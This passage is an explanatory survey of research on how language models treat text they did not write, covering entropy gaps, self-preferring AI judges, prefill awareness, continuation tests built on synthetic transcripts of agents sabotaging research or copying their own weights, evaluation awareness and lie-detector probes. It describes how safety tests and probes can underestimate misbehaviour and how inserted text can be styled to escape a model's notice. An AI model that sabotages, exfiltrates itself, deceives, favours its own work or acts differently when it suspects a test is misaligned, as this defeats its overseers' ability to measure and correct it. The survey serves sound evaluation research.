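He and colleagues found that models recover from a damaged history, and Sinha and colleagues found the reverse, but the two studies measured different things. Many sentences could reasonably follow a passage from Wikipedia, and a model can write one of them by relying mostly on the last few words. As it writes more, the damaged part of the history gets further away and matters less. A running total has only one correct value, and a model that answers directly works it out from the total in its previous reply, so if that total is wrong, nothing later in the conversation corrects it.

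In terms of the earlier table, fluent writing usually has a high chance of recovery at each step, while an uncorrected counter has almost none. Self-conditioning raises the 1% error rate itself once there are mistakes in the history, so errors build up faster than the table shows. Many real tasks involve both errors that the model recovers from and errors that persist. For example, a model that gets a date wrong at the start of an essay may write well to the end but base its whole argument on the wrong date. In programming, an error message can correct the model as Serval's reminders did.

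How much a tester can rely on correct histories therefore depends on the task. They are a reasonable substitute for the model's own history for measuring the fluency of open-ended text, provided that the model samples its words instead of always taking the most likely one. When later steps depend on earlier ones, the tester also needs to know how often the model recovers from mistakes, and can find out by letting it run on its own history or by planting a mistake.

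Developers can also train a model on its own samples, as MIXER did and as reinforcement learning does now, so that the model learns from histories that contain its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest this kind of training is one reason wrong totals did not affect the Qwen3 thinking models.

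## Does a model predict differently when the text is its own?

Text from another source can be free of mistakes and still differ from anything the tested model would have written. Testers who use such text assume that the model predicts much the same whoever wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this assumption in May 2026. It failed for large chat models, though by less than their paper's headline figure suggests.

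### Five models and five sets of answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey had five instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions in a chat) answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do airplanes stay in the sky?" and "What causes earthquakes?". The researchers then ran every set of answers through all five models with teacher forcing and measured the entropy of the predictions. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

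Mathematics alone does not guarantee that a model's entropy is lower on its own text. The KL identity in the section on fixed text implies that no model has a lower average log loss on a text than its author does, but it compares different models on one text, and it concerns log loss, not entropy. A model's entropy could easily be lower on somebody else's text, for instance if the other writer used only stock phrases like "Once upon a time". The base model in the study showed no gap between its own text and other text.

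The gap also depended on model size. Models with around 2 billion parameters had no gap, while those with 70 billion had a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats. A prediction with entropy H is as uncertain as a choice among e^H equally likely tokens, so these gaps are equivalent to choosing among 11% to 49% more tokens on text the model didn't write.

The paper's abstract reports a much larger contrast, with entropy 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own text, but that figure compares chat replies with web text, which differ in more than authorship. A tester who replaces one model's chat answers with another's should expect a difference of tenths of a nat.

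Within a chat, the entropy of a model's predictions depends on the role the text appears under as well as on who wrote it, so the same words can give different entropy measurements under different roles. Entropy drops mainly in text under the assistant marker, and it drops most when the model has its default Assistant character rather than one assigned by a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation).

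Asvin G. and Lindsey measured OLMo-3 after each stage of its training to find out when the gap arises. The first two stages were enough to produce some of it, even though the model doesn't learn from answers it writes during training until the last stage, reinforcement learning. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in the second, preference training, it learns to favour the better of two given answers.

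Asvin G. and Lindsey call this surprising and suggest a feedback loop. Training makes the model more confident on text in the assistant's format, so its own replies contain more tokens to which it gave a high probability. Those tokens then make its next predictions more certain. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't rule out that reinforcement learning adds something different in kind.

### How a surprising token affects the next prediction

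The feedback loop relies on a link between the last token and the next prediction, which Asvin G. and Lindsey measured directly. They recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction after a fixed piece of text, then added one token and recorded the new entropy, H′. They repeated this with 20 tokens from different ranks of the original prediction, from the most likely to much less likely ones. In one example, the top choice was "were", and less likely choices included "lived" and "built".

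The surprise S of a token is its log loss. If a model samples from its own prediction, the surprise of the token it draws is on average equal to the entropy. S − H is therefore the excess surprise, and a straight line roughly described its effect:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The slope a gives the strength of the reaction to excess surprise, and β is the relative change in entropy when the token was exactly as surprising as the average draw. Here is an invented case with H = 1 nat and a = 0.2:

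| Surprise of the added token | New entropy if β = 0 | New entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 nats | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3.0 nats | 1.40 | 1.10 |

Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted the line in three settings: a chat model at the start of its reply, the same chat model on web text without chat formatting, and its base model on web text. The slope was similar in all three. β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat setting, where entropy fell even after a token of average surprise. Some of that fall may come from measuring at the start of the reply, because the first word can determine much of what follows.

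The equation shows how another writer's text could raise a model's entropy even if the model doesn't recognize who wrote it. When a model samples its own text at the normal temperature, excess surprise averages zero. Another writer will more often choose words to which the model gave a low probability, and each of these makes the next prediction less certain.

How a model's own text was sampled also matters. The most likely token never has a surprise above the entropy, so a model that always takes its top choice never has positive excess surprise. By the fitted line, this lowers its entropy compared with ordinary sampling. Two testers who both use a model's own text could therefore get different readings if they chose different sampling settings.

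Asvin G. and Lindsey then looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They sorted its activations into groups by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group, which gave a series of points from low to high surprise. Shifting the activations in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers towards the high-surprise points raised output entropy, and shifting them towards the low-surprise points lowered it. The text stayed the same, so the shift in the activations must have caused the change in entropy.

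The model also represents the entropy of its own prediction, but changing that representation had almost no effect. The researchers steered it towards values from 0 to 0.93 nats, and the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. This comparison is slightly uneven because they applied a larger shift to fewer layers. Still, the result shows that a probe can accurately read a quantity from activations that have little influence on the model's output.

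### Different internal directions for own and borrowed text

A probe often works by finding a direction in the activations along which some quantity increases. If surprise increases along the same direction in all text, a probe trained on borrowed text can also measure it in the model's own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the direction for surprise in the model's own text was nearly orthogonal to the one in borrowed text, and the same was true for entropy. Moving along one direction therefore barely changes the position along the other. They kept the model and the chat format the same, so neither can explain the difference.

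They also made a wider comparison of eight quantities, including the surprise of the latest token and running averages of surprise and entropy. The reference was a base model's activations on web text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite, with 0 for orthogonal. When the chat model also processed web text, the similarity was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When it processed its own replies, the similarity was between −0.06 and −0.38 for all eight.

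For most of the quantities, the points representing low to high values kept much the same relative arrangement even when their directions changed. The information is still present in the model's own text, but a fixed probe would measure along the wrong direction. Chat replies and web text also differ in format and subject, so this wider comparison is weaker evidence about authorship than the controlled one.

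### Topics settled before the first word

An opening that the model didn't write can also take its reply in a direction it was unlikely to choose. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts in which one left the topic open and the other named it, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They first sampled 50 replies to each open prompt from a chat model and from its base model. For all eight open prompts, the chat model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did, and covered fewer topics overall.

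All 50 replies started from the same prompt, so the range of likely topics was already narrow before the model produced a word. This does not by itself show that the model had a plan, because a model with only a strong tendency to write about pizza would produce the same counts.

Next, the researchers took the first few tokens of the chat model's own answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and placed them at the start of its reply to each of the two prompts. These tokens were on-policy after the specific prompt but off-policy after the open one. They then sampled ten continuations for each combination and measured the average entropy from token 6 to token 300.

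The chat model's entropy was higher after the open prompt in all eight subjects. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the plots, abstract and discussion all match the result given here.) The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because "Haggis is" narrows an otherwise very open reply. The base model is a useful control because its entropy should also have been higher after open questions if they simply led to less predictable answers.

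The result fits the idea that the inserted words conflicted with a topic the chat model had already chosen. But "Haggis is" is also an unlikely way to begin a reply about any food, so the reaction to surprising tokens may account for some of the increase. An average over almost 300 tokens also doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

A related experiment gives some idea of how quickly such effects fade. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, with system prompts that made it a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. He then ran each answer through the model twice with teacher forcing, once under the original system prompt and once under "You are a helpful assistant". Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt as under the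 original, but by token 80 the difference was much smaller.

These are running averages from the first token onward, so they include the high early values. The difference on later tokens must therefore have shrunk faster than the averages did. After a few dozen words in a pirate's voice, the model predicts more pirate talk under either prompt, so the prompt matters less.

### Likely text or own text?

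None of these effects requires a model to recognise its own writing. A model gives most of its own text a high probability, and its predictions could depend on that alone. Researchers have argued over the same question about language models used as judges to grade answers. Judges often give their own answers higher marks than those answers deserve, which is called self-preference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked a model's preference for its own text to its ability to recognise that text. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, the versions that recognised their own summaries more reliably also preferred them more strongly. They point out that this correlation doesn't prove that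 recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause. They used conversations in which people had voted for one of two models' answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. To explain this gap, they examined perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, which is low for text that a model predicts well.

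Four of the six open models that Wataoka and colleagues tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four treated their own answers about the same as other answers. On this account, a judge favours its own text because that text is familiar. However, the researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities weren't available.

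Later work suggests that perplexity explains only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges choosing between answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and perplexity difference. Correlations of this size account for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At equal perplexity differences, the judge still chose an English answer more often when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

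Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether programs would pass tests, which a computer can check. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed tests that its own programs had failed by the same rate for unrelated models' programs, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48. It was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for simple instructions, so the bias was clear only for code. Because a quarter is a wide band, a judge's own programs may still have been the most predictable ones within it.

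Whether judges recognized a program as their own separated the cases better. Across nine open-weight judges, the ratio was 1.88 when they correctly identified their own program and 0.72 when they failed to. GPT-5 had the largest bias, wrongly passing 38.0% of its own failed tests compared with 1.9% of those of unrelated models.

Such a difference could arise because the mistakes of strong models are harder to spot. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues make this objection to much of the earlier work in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). A judge that couldn't solve a problem may favour a wrong answer, whoever wrote that answer. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how much less the judge favoured the replacement.

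On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments. For Llama-3.1-8B on a reading test, the average probability of choosing its own wrong answer was 33.5%, 7.6 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. For Gemma-2-9B on general instructions, the average probability was 43.5%, and 22.9 points of that remained after the control. GPT-5's bias in the programming test also remained after a similar check by Pombal and colleagues. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 5.45 times as likely to pass its own program.

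In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges on work that contained none of their own wording. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, they found no self-preference in the average score among the eight judges that made meaningful distinctions. This fits the perplexity account, but it fits equally well with the explanation that judges prefer text whose style they recognise as their own, since the selections had no style to recognise.

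They then added a label to each selection, which was sometimes false:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference. So a label can change how a model responds to the same text. In a conversation, the assistant marker also labels text as the model's own, whoever wrote it. The marker may have a similar effect on answers the model didn't write, although Chae and colleagues tested only judges' scores.

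Likelihood alone doesn't explain which texts models claim as their own. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked the model which of two texts it had written. Its own texts had clearly lower perplexity than human ones, but its answers correlated with perplexity at no more than 0.16, and in most comparisons it would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

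Asvin G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct almost never claimed to have written famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it has very low entropy on them. It claimed its own summaries with an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and summaries by other chat models with about the same probability. Its answers seem to depend on whether a text matches its usual style, so it can misidentify another model's text as its own.

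But a model's answers about authorship may depend on a different process from the one behind the entropy gap. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports of prefilling use a different internal mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy. So even if perplexity doesn't explain which text models claim as their own or prefer, it could still be the main cause of the entropy gap. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of that gap to surprise and left the rest unexplained. A direct test would match the model's own text and borrowed text on surprise, token by token, and measure the remaining gap.

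### Reading numbers off borrowed text

A tester can often allow for the gap without knowing its cause. Entropy measured on another model's answers will tend to overstate how uncertain a large chat model is in its own replies. Suppose a developer wants an alarm for unusually uncertain replies, and the model averages 0.5 nats on another model's answers and 0.2 on its own. An alarm set at 0.6 is only slightly above the first average but three times the second, so it could miss unusually uncertain replies in real use. The developer can avoid this by setting the threshold on the model's own replies, sampled with the settings that users will have.

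The prompt affects the measured likelihood of a text as much as the author does. A model's own answer can look unlikely if the tester removes the system prompt it was written with, and most of the difference is in the opening tokens. Reporting the first few dozen tokens separately would show whether the likelihood is low throughout the answer or mainly reflects a mismatch at the start.

A probe that reads a model's activations may need more than a new threshold to work on the model's own text. If a quantity lies along a different direction in that text, a probe trained on borrowed text can miss it at any threshold. The evidence for such a change concerns entropy and surprise, so it doesn't show that probes for other things, such as deception, fail in the same way.

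The size of any correction is also uncertain for current models. Asvin G. and Lindsey used 20 simple questions and open models much less capable than the best ones, and ran some of the experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which dates from 2024. They did not test agents, whose histories mix their own text with web pages, files and program output. An agent may write two lines and then read two thousand from a file, and these experiments don't show whether the gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats would grow, shrink or disappear in such a history.

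## Do models notice inserted text, and does that spoil safety tests?

Besides becoming less certain on text it didn't write, a model might notice that words presented as its own were inserted, and treat them differently. A safety test that uses inserted text would then partly measure how the model responds to tampering. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported how often models notice inserted text, an ability they call prefill awareness, and what the models do when they notice it.

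### Everyday preferences

Harmful text is a poor test of prefill awareness because a model that breaks off from a sentence about taking over the world may have spotted the insertion, or may simply be refusing to continue text like that. Wang and colleagues therefore used everyday choices, such as knitting or origami. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of these questions, and removing duplicates left 1,527. The researchers put each question to the tested model in seven different wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Without this filter, an inserted argument for knitting might have matched what the model would have written anyway.

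They then inserted an argument for or against the model's usual choice, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. In the main experiment, the tested model had written the arguments itself, on request, in a separate conversation. These arguments were off-policy only because they came from another context, so they are probably harder to spot than another model's writing.

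The researchers counted a model as resisting if GPT-5 judged that its final answer departed from the inserted position. They counted it as detecting the insertion if it answered "not me" instead of "me" when asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. The model had to answer this question without reasoning first.

Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and never flagged a reply that the researchers had left alone. Its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning was 67.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of insertions a model flags and the share of untouched replies it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. Because Opus had no false positives, this score means that it caught about 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of them. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek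 V3, flagged almost nothing.

Across models, placements and directions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. Opus often did one without the other:

| Where the opposing text was | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it but didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The correlation compares averages, so it doesn't show a link that exists between individual replies. For inserted reasoning, the figures imply that Opus resisted roughly 70% of the insertions it flagged and just under 40% of the rest. Noticing the insertion may have helped Opus resist it. But Opus was asked about tampering after it had answered, so resisting may also have helped it notice, because its answer then contradicted the inserted reasoning. In one case, Opus explained its verdict by pointing out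 that the reasoning favoured saltwater but the answer was freshwater.

### The wording of the question

Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. Opus did better in every condition when it could reason before answering, or when the question explained how prefill attacks work. Under the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. It did worse in every condition when the question only asked whether it had written every word itself, without mentioning tampering.

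The 95% probably overstates how well Opus would do in a more careful test. Outsiders can't write into its hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, inside a thinking tag. In 97% of the cases where Opus flagged inserted reasoning, its explanation cited an odd structure, usually that tag, which it rarely writes in answer to a casual question. For insertions at the start of the answer, 77% of the explanations cited a voice unlike Opus's own. A model's explanation doesn't always give the real reason for its verdict, but the tag is a clue that would be missing if the text were inserted into the hidden reasoning.

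Wang and colleagues also warned Opus in the system prompt that some of its text might not be its own. The warning raised detection of opposing insertions by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance to them by 17 to 45. It also caused some overcorrection. When the earlier turn was untouched, Opus abandoned its own position 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning.

### Style affects detection, direction affects resistance

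To separate the style of an insertion from its content, the researchers had four other models rephrase the arguments without changing the position. This raised the odds of detection by a factor of 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would turn a 20% chance of detection into 54%. The change of style had no effect on detection by Gemini 3 Flash. Rephrasing had essentially no effect on resistance once the researchers accounted for which option the text favoured.

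The direction of the argument had the opposite pattern, affecting resistance much more than detection. For all eight models, the odds of resisting were between 6.5 and 32.4 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it supported it. A factor of 32.4 turns a 3% chance into 50%. Some of this difference is built into the measure, since a model has little reason to abandon a position it already holds. Direction affected detection by factors of 1.7 to 3.7, and the effect was not statistically significant for Haiku.

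Resistance therefore looks more like a return to habit than a response to tampering. Opus resisted more often on questions where its preference was steadier, while its detection rate stayed flat. On 331 higher-stakes questions about morality and about behaviour such as deception and seeking power, its resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy in detecting the insertion fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

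In the high-stakes replies where Opus resisted, it almost never said that somebody else had written the text. It usually treated the text as its own mistake or blamed a loaded question. In one example, the researchers inserted an earlier turn arguing that waking a niece for school was immoral. Opus reversed the verdict and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

Since detection depends so much on style, evaluators can reduce it by imitating the tested model. When the writer of the insertions had five of the model's normal answers as examples, Opus's detection rates for the three placements fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

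A large enough difference in style can make some models notice insertions they would otherwise miss. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions rewritten in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 96% of those rewritten in cutesy internet slang full of "uwu". DeepSeek V3 flagged only 7.5% of the slang insertions.

### Disowned transcripts

Wang and colleagues also ran a safety-relevant continuation test like UK AISI's, using 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things like sabotaging research or copying their own weights without permission. After the tested model wrote the next step, the researchers asked it who had written the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 said it had not written the earlier steps in 88% of the transcripts.

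All those transcripts were inserted, so "not me" was always the right answer. A model that always denied producing bad behaviour, even its own, would have scored just as well. The researchers had no false-positive rate to compare with the 88%, because measuring one requires transcripts in which Opus seriously misbehaved by itself, and these are hard to obtain.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used prefills to get harmful replies from open models and then asked the models whether they had meant what they said. The models answered yes less often for prefilled replies than for natural ones, but this difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed a direction linked to refusal from the models' weights. Removing a random direction often reduced the difference too, so refusal doesn't fully explain it. Still, a model that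 denies meaning a harmful reply may be reacting largely to the harm. The models could also answer quite differently when asked about tampering instead of intention.

### Success, hidden tags and unmentioned changes

For harmless work, researchers can easily get a control by collecting each model's own transcripts. Wang and colleagues had six models fix bugs in real software, carry out other harmless tasks as agents, and chat with a simulated user. They then asked each model about its own and other models' transcripts. With the basic question, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80.0% on the coding work and 52.3% on the chats, while GPT-5.2's was 41.0% on coding and 74.0% on chats.

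Rewording the question changed the results again. When the question mentioned prefill attacks and asked the model to reason first, Opus 4.5's score on coding fell to 52.2%. A detailed description of such attacks raised Opus 4.6's score from 54.3% to 86.3%. If a model could reliably recognize its own writing, its score shouldn't vary this much with the wording of the question.

Some models seemed to judge the quality of the work instead of its source. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim coding transcripts as their own if they ended in success. After reading one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, Gemini claimed it and explained, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. In a test with only inserted transcripts, it would have appeared to detect them almost perfectly.

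Another clue came from Inspect, the UK AISI program the researchers used to run the evaluations. When Inspect reloaded saved conversations, it could add a hidden tag containing encoded data to messages from GPT-5.2. Inspect's viewer didn't show the tags, but the tested model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Opus 4.5 attributed 34% of the chats to another author when the tags were present and 10% when they weren't. On the coding work, the rate was lower with the tags (43%) than without them (51%), but the difference was only four transcripts out of 47. Evaluators can catch problems like this by checking the raw text the software sends to the model.

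These comparisons also mix a model's ability to recognise text with differences in the tasks it completed. To compare all models on the same conversations, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations in various ways, then asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn had been changed. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. Three older GPT models scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the original turns as more likely to have been changed than the replacements. The models generally hadn't written the rest of the conversation either, so this test mainly measures whether a model can tell that a turn doesn't fit its surroundings.

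When the researchers only asked the models to continue, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. In one case, they replaced a turn in a conversation about a Holocaust denier with a passage about the software tool LangChain. When asked how likely tampering was, Claude Sonnet 4 said 100%, but when told to continue, it carried on with the original subject and didn't mention the passage.

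A model could notice a change without mentioning it, so researchers also need to check whether its behaviour changes. Here it barely changed, with the share of replies that simply continued the conversation averaging about 3 percentage points higher for altered conversations than for original ones.

*Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same team, describes the ability as shallow, inconsistent and rarely spontaneous. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues had reported in a 2025 post that models rarely seem to detect tampering with their reasoning. The June results are closer to these earlier findings than the 95% figure suggests. Half of the models in the preference test flagged almost nothing, and even Opus usually had to be asked before it flagged inserted text.

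### How a model reaches its verdict

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to find what such a verdict depends on. They used the paired prompts described earlier, one asking about any food and the other about haggis. A system prompt told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the question, examine its answer and give a verdict.

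As a model processes text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for the user's words with those from the paired prompt. They left the answer's text and its stored numbers unchanged.

In one version, the model had freely chosen a food and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its reply. The researchers then swapped in the stored numbers from the haggis prompt, so the request no longer matched the answer. In all eight subjects, the model reported a prefill for at least some timings of the swap.

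In the other version, the model had been asked about any food, but its reply began with inserted text about haggis. The researchers ran this with the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict that its reply was prefilled a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Swapping in the numbers from the haggis prompt made the request match the answer, and the probability fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

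The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model examined it. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the request only when it has to judge the answer. This would help explain why models that can detect a change when asked rarely mention it unprompted.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into a part within the activations that represent surprise and entropy and a part outside them. Adding back only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding back only the second had the full effect. So a tester can't substitute the rise in entropy on borrowed text for the model's explicit report, or vice versa.

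The researchers interpret the stored numbers as the model's intention, meaning the topic it had settled on before writing. A simpler possibility is that the model compares the question with the answer. If it has apparently been asked about haggis and has written about pizza, it can detect the mismatch without any record of what it meant to say.

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports an experiment that addresses part of this objection. The researchers gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, they asked whether the model had meant to say that, and it usually said the word was an accident. When the researchers repeated the exchange, they added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations before the forced word. The model then often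 accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

In this experiment, the written question stayed the same and had no connection with bread. Adding the pattern during the follow-up question had no similar effect, so the pattern didn't simply make the model more willing to accept anything related to bread. The model's verdict seems to depend on what it represented before it replied. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The researchers call such abilities highly unreliable and dependent on context.

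A model that can check its earlier activations could, in principle, detect inserted text that perfectly matches its style, because the text would still conflict with what it had been about to generate. But in the preference test, Opus 4.5 flagged at most 6% of the inserted arguments once they imitated its style, even though they opposed its stable preferences.

### What happens to the measured rate

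Suppose a model would continue sabotage 20% of the time if it treated the earlier steps as its own, and never if it recognised them as inserted. A continuation test will then show a rate of 10% if the model recognises half of the transcripts, and 2.4% if it recognises 88%. A developer who took 2.4% as the model's tendency to continue its own sabotage would underestimate that tendency by a factor of about eight.

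Evaluators can't easily correct for this by asking the model afterwards whether it wrote the text. The question itself may prompt the comparison that leads to the answer, so a model that answers "not me" may not have noticed anything while it was working. A model that can recognize inserted text may also still go along with it. Opus went along with 28% of the inserted openings that opposed its preferences, even though it later flagged them.

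The result can also be unreliable when the model rarely or never detects the inserted text. In the preference test, when text opposing Opus's preferences was inserted into its reasoning, Opus resisted about a quarter of the insertions without flagging them, apparently because it returned to what it normally prefers. A model that normally behaves well might likewise return to good behavior after an inserted record of sabotage. If the model had started the sabotage itself, something in the situation would have led it to do so, and might well keep it going. The inserted record doesn't recreate that cause, so the measured rate of continued sabotage could be too low.

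The size of this error is unknown, because measuring it would require the model's own sabotage for comparison. The error matters less if the developer is asking about sabotage inherited from another model, because resistance is then part of what the developer wants to measure, whatever causes it.

The problem also affects comparisons between models. In the continuation test by Wang and colleagues, newer models avoided continuing the misbehaviour more often than older ones. GPT-5.2 avoided it about 94% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. The researchers give four possible explanations: newer models may be more inclined to return to good behaviour, better at recognising bad behaviour, better at detecting prefills, or better at detecting tests. The test was meant to measure only the first.

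### Suspicion of being tested

The last of those explanations is a separate problem, called evaluation awareness. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines it as models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result. A model that wrote every word of its own history can still suspect a test because the company in the scenario seems made up. A model can also notice inserted text without suspecting a test, because in ordinary use developers can edit a conversation's history and agents can take over each other's work.

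Noticing inserted text can still lead a model to infer that it is in a test. If users seldom insert text into a model's replies, an insertion is a sign of a test. That may apply more to recent Claude models, for which Anthropic's API rejects prefills.

Inserted text that sounds like another model and a scenario with an unconvincing company need different remedies, because fixing one doesn't fix the other. An evaluator can separate their effects by running the same harmless task in the same scenario twice, once from the model's own earlier work and once from another model's work of similar quality. Any suspicion raised by the scenario should be present in both runs, so a consistent difference in behaviour would suggest that the inserted history caused it.

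## Do probes and monitors tested on borrowed text work on the model's own?

Developers also want to catch lies and harmful actions in ordinary use, when nobody has inserted anything into the model's replies. They can train a probe on the model's activations, or use a language model as a monitor to rate what the first model writes or does. Both kinds of detector need examples for training and testing, and most available examples are text the watched model didn't write. A detector could score well on those and still miss the model's own lies.

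Developers borrow examples because natural ones are scarce. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that nobody has examples from a highly capable misaligned model, which may be the case that matters most. It is also hard to prove that a model lied, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to produce the words. Researchers need some other way of detecting the lie to tell which, so their test sets can contain only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

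With borrowed text, a developer doesn't have to wait for the model to lie or plan harm. Somebody else writes the lie or harmful plan, and the developer feeds it to the model and trains a probe on the resulting activations. *Coup probes*, an early proposal for catching catastrophic actions this way, reports an encouraging toy experiment in which probes trained on harmful text that the model wouldn't write also worked on harmful text that it wrote after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round its refusals). But *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the safety research group FAR.AI, calls it an open question whether lie detectors that work on borrowed text are practical.

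### Four combinations of borrowed and own text

In July 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI reported a direct test in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used a probe to decide who checks a model's preference-training data, which consisted of pairs of replies, one truthful and one deceptive. Replies that the probe flagged went to an expensive labeller who recognises lies, and the rest went to a cheap labeller who tends to be fooled by plausible lies.

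The probe was a linear classifier that read the model's middle layer at the last token of each reply. The researchers simulated both labellers with fixed scores: 2 for a lie the probe missed, 1 for any truthful reply, and −1 for a flagged lie. A missed lie was therefore ranked above the truthful reply about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie about 12% of the time. They then trained the language model on these rankings.

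The replies came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples in which an AI system has access to an awkward fact. In one, new irrigation equipment has raised a farm's efficiency by only 10%. The truthful reply gives this figure, while the deceptive one claims "almost a 50% boost". People or leading commercial models wrote the replies, so the text was borrowed for the Llama models in the test.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had each Llama model write its own truthful and deceptive replies, and kept the ones that another model, GPT-4o-mini, confirmed as such. Models seldom lie unasked, so the researchers usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response". The prompt included this instruction only while the model was writing, so the lies are the model's own text only in a loose sense.

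The researchers then trained probes and fine-tuned models on each kind of text, which gave four combinations of probe and model. A false alarm is a truthful reply that the probe flags.

| Probe trained on | Fine-tuning text | False alarms, 8 billion parameters | False alarms, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | Borrowed | Fewest | Fewest |
| Borrowed | Own | Most, over half of truthful replies at the strictest settings | Most |
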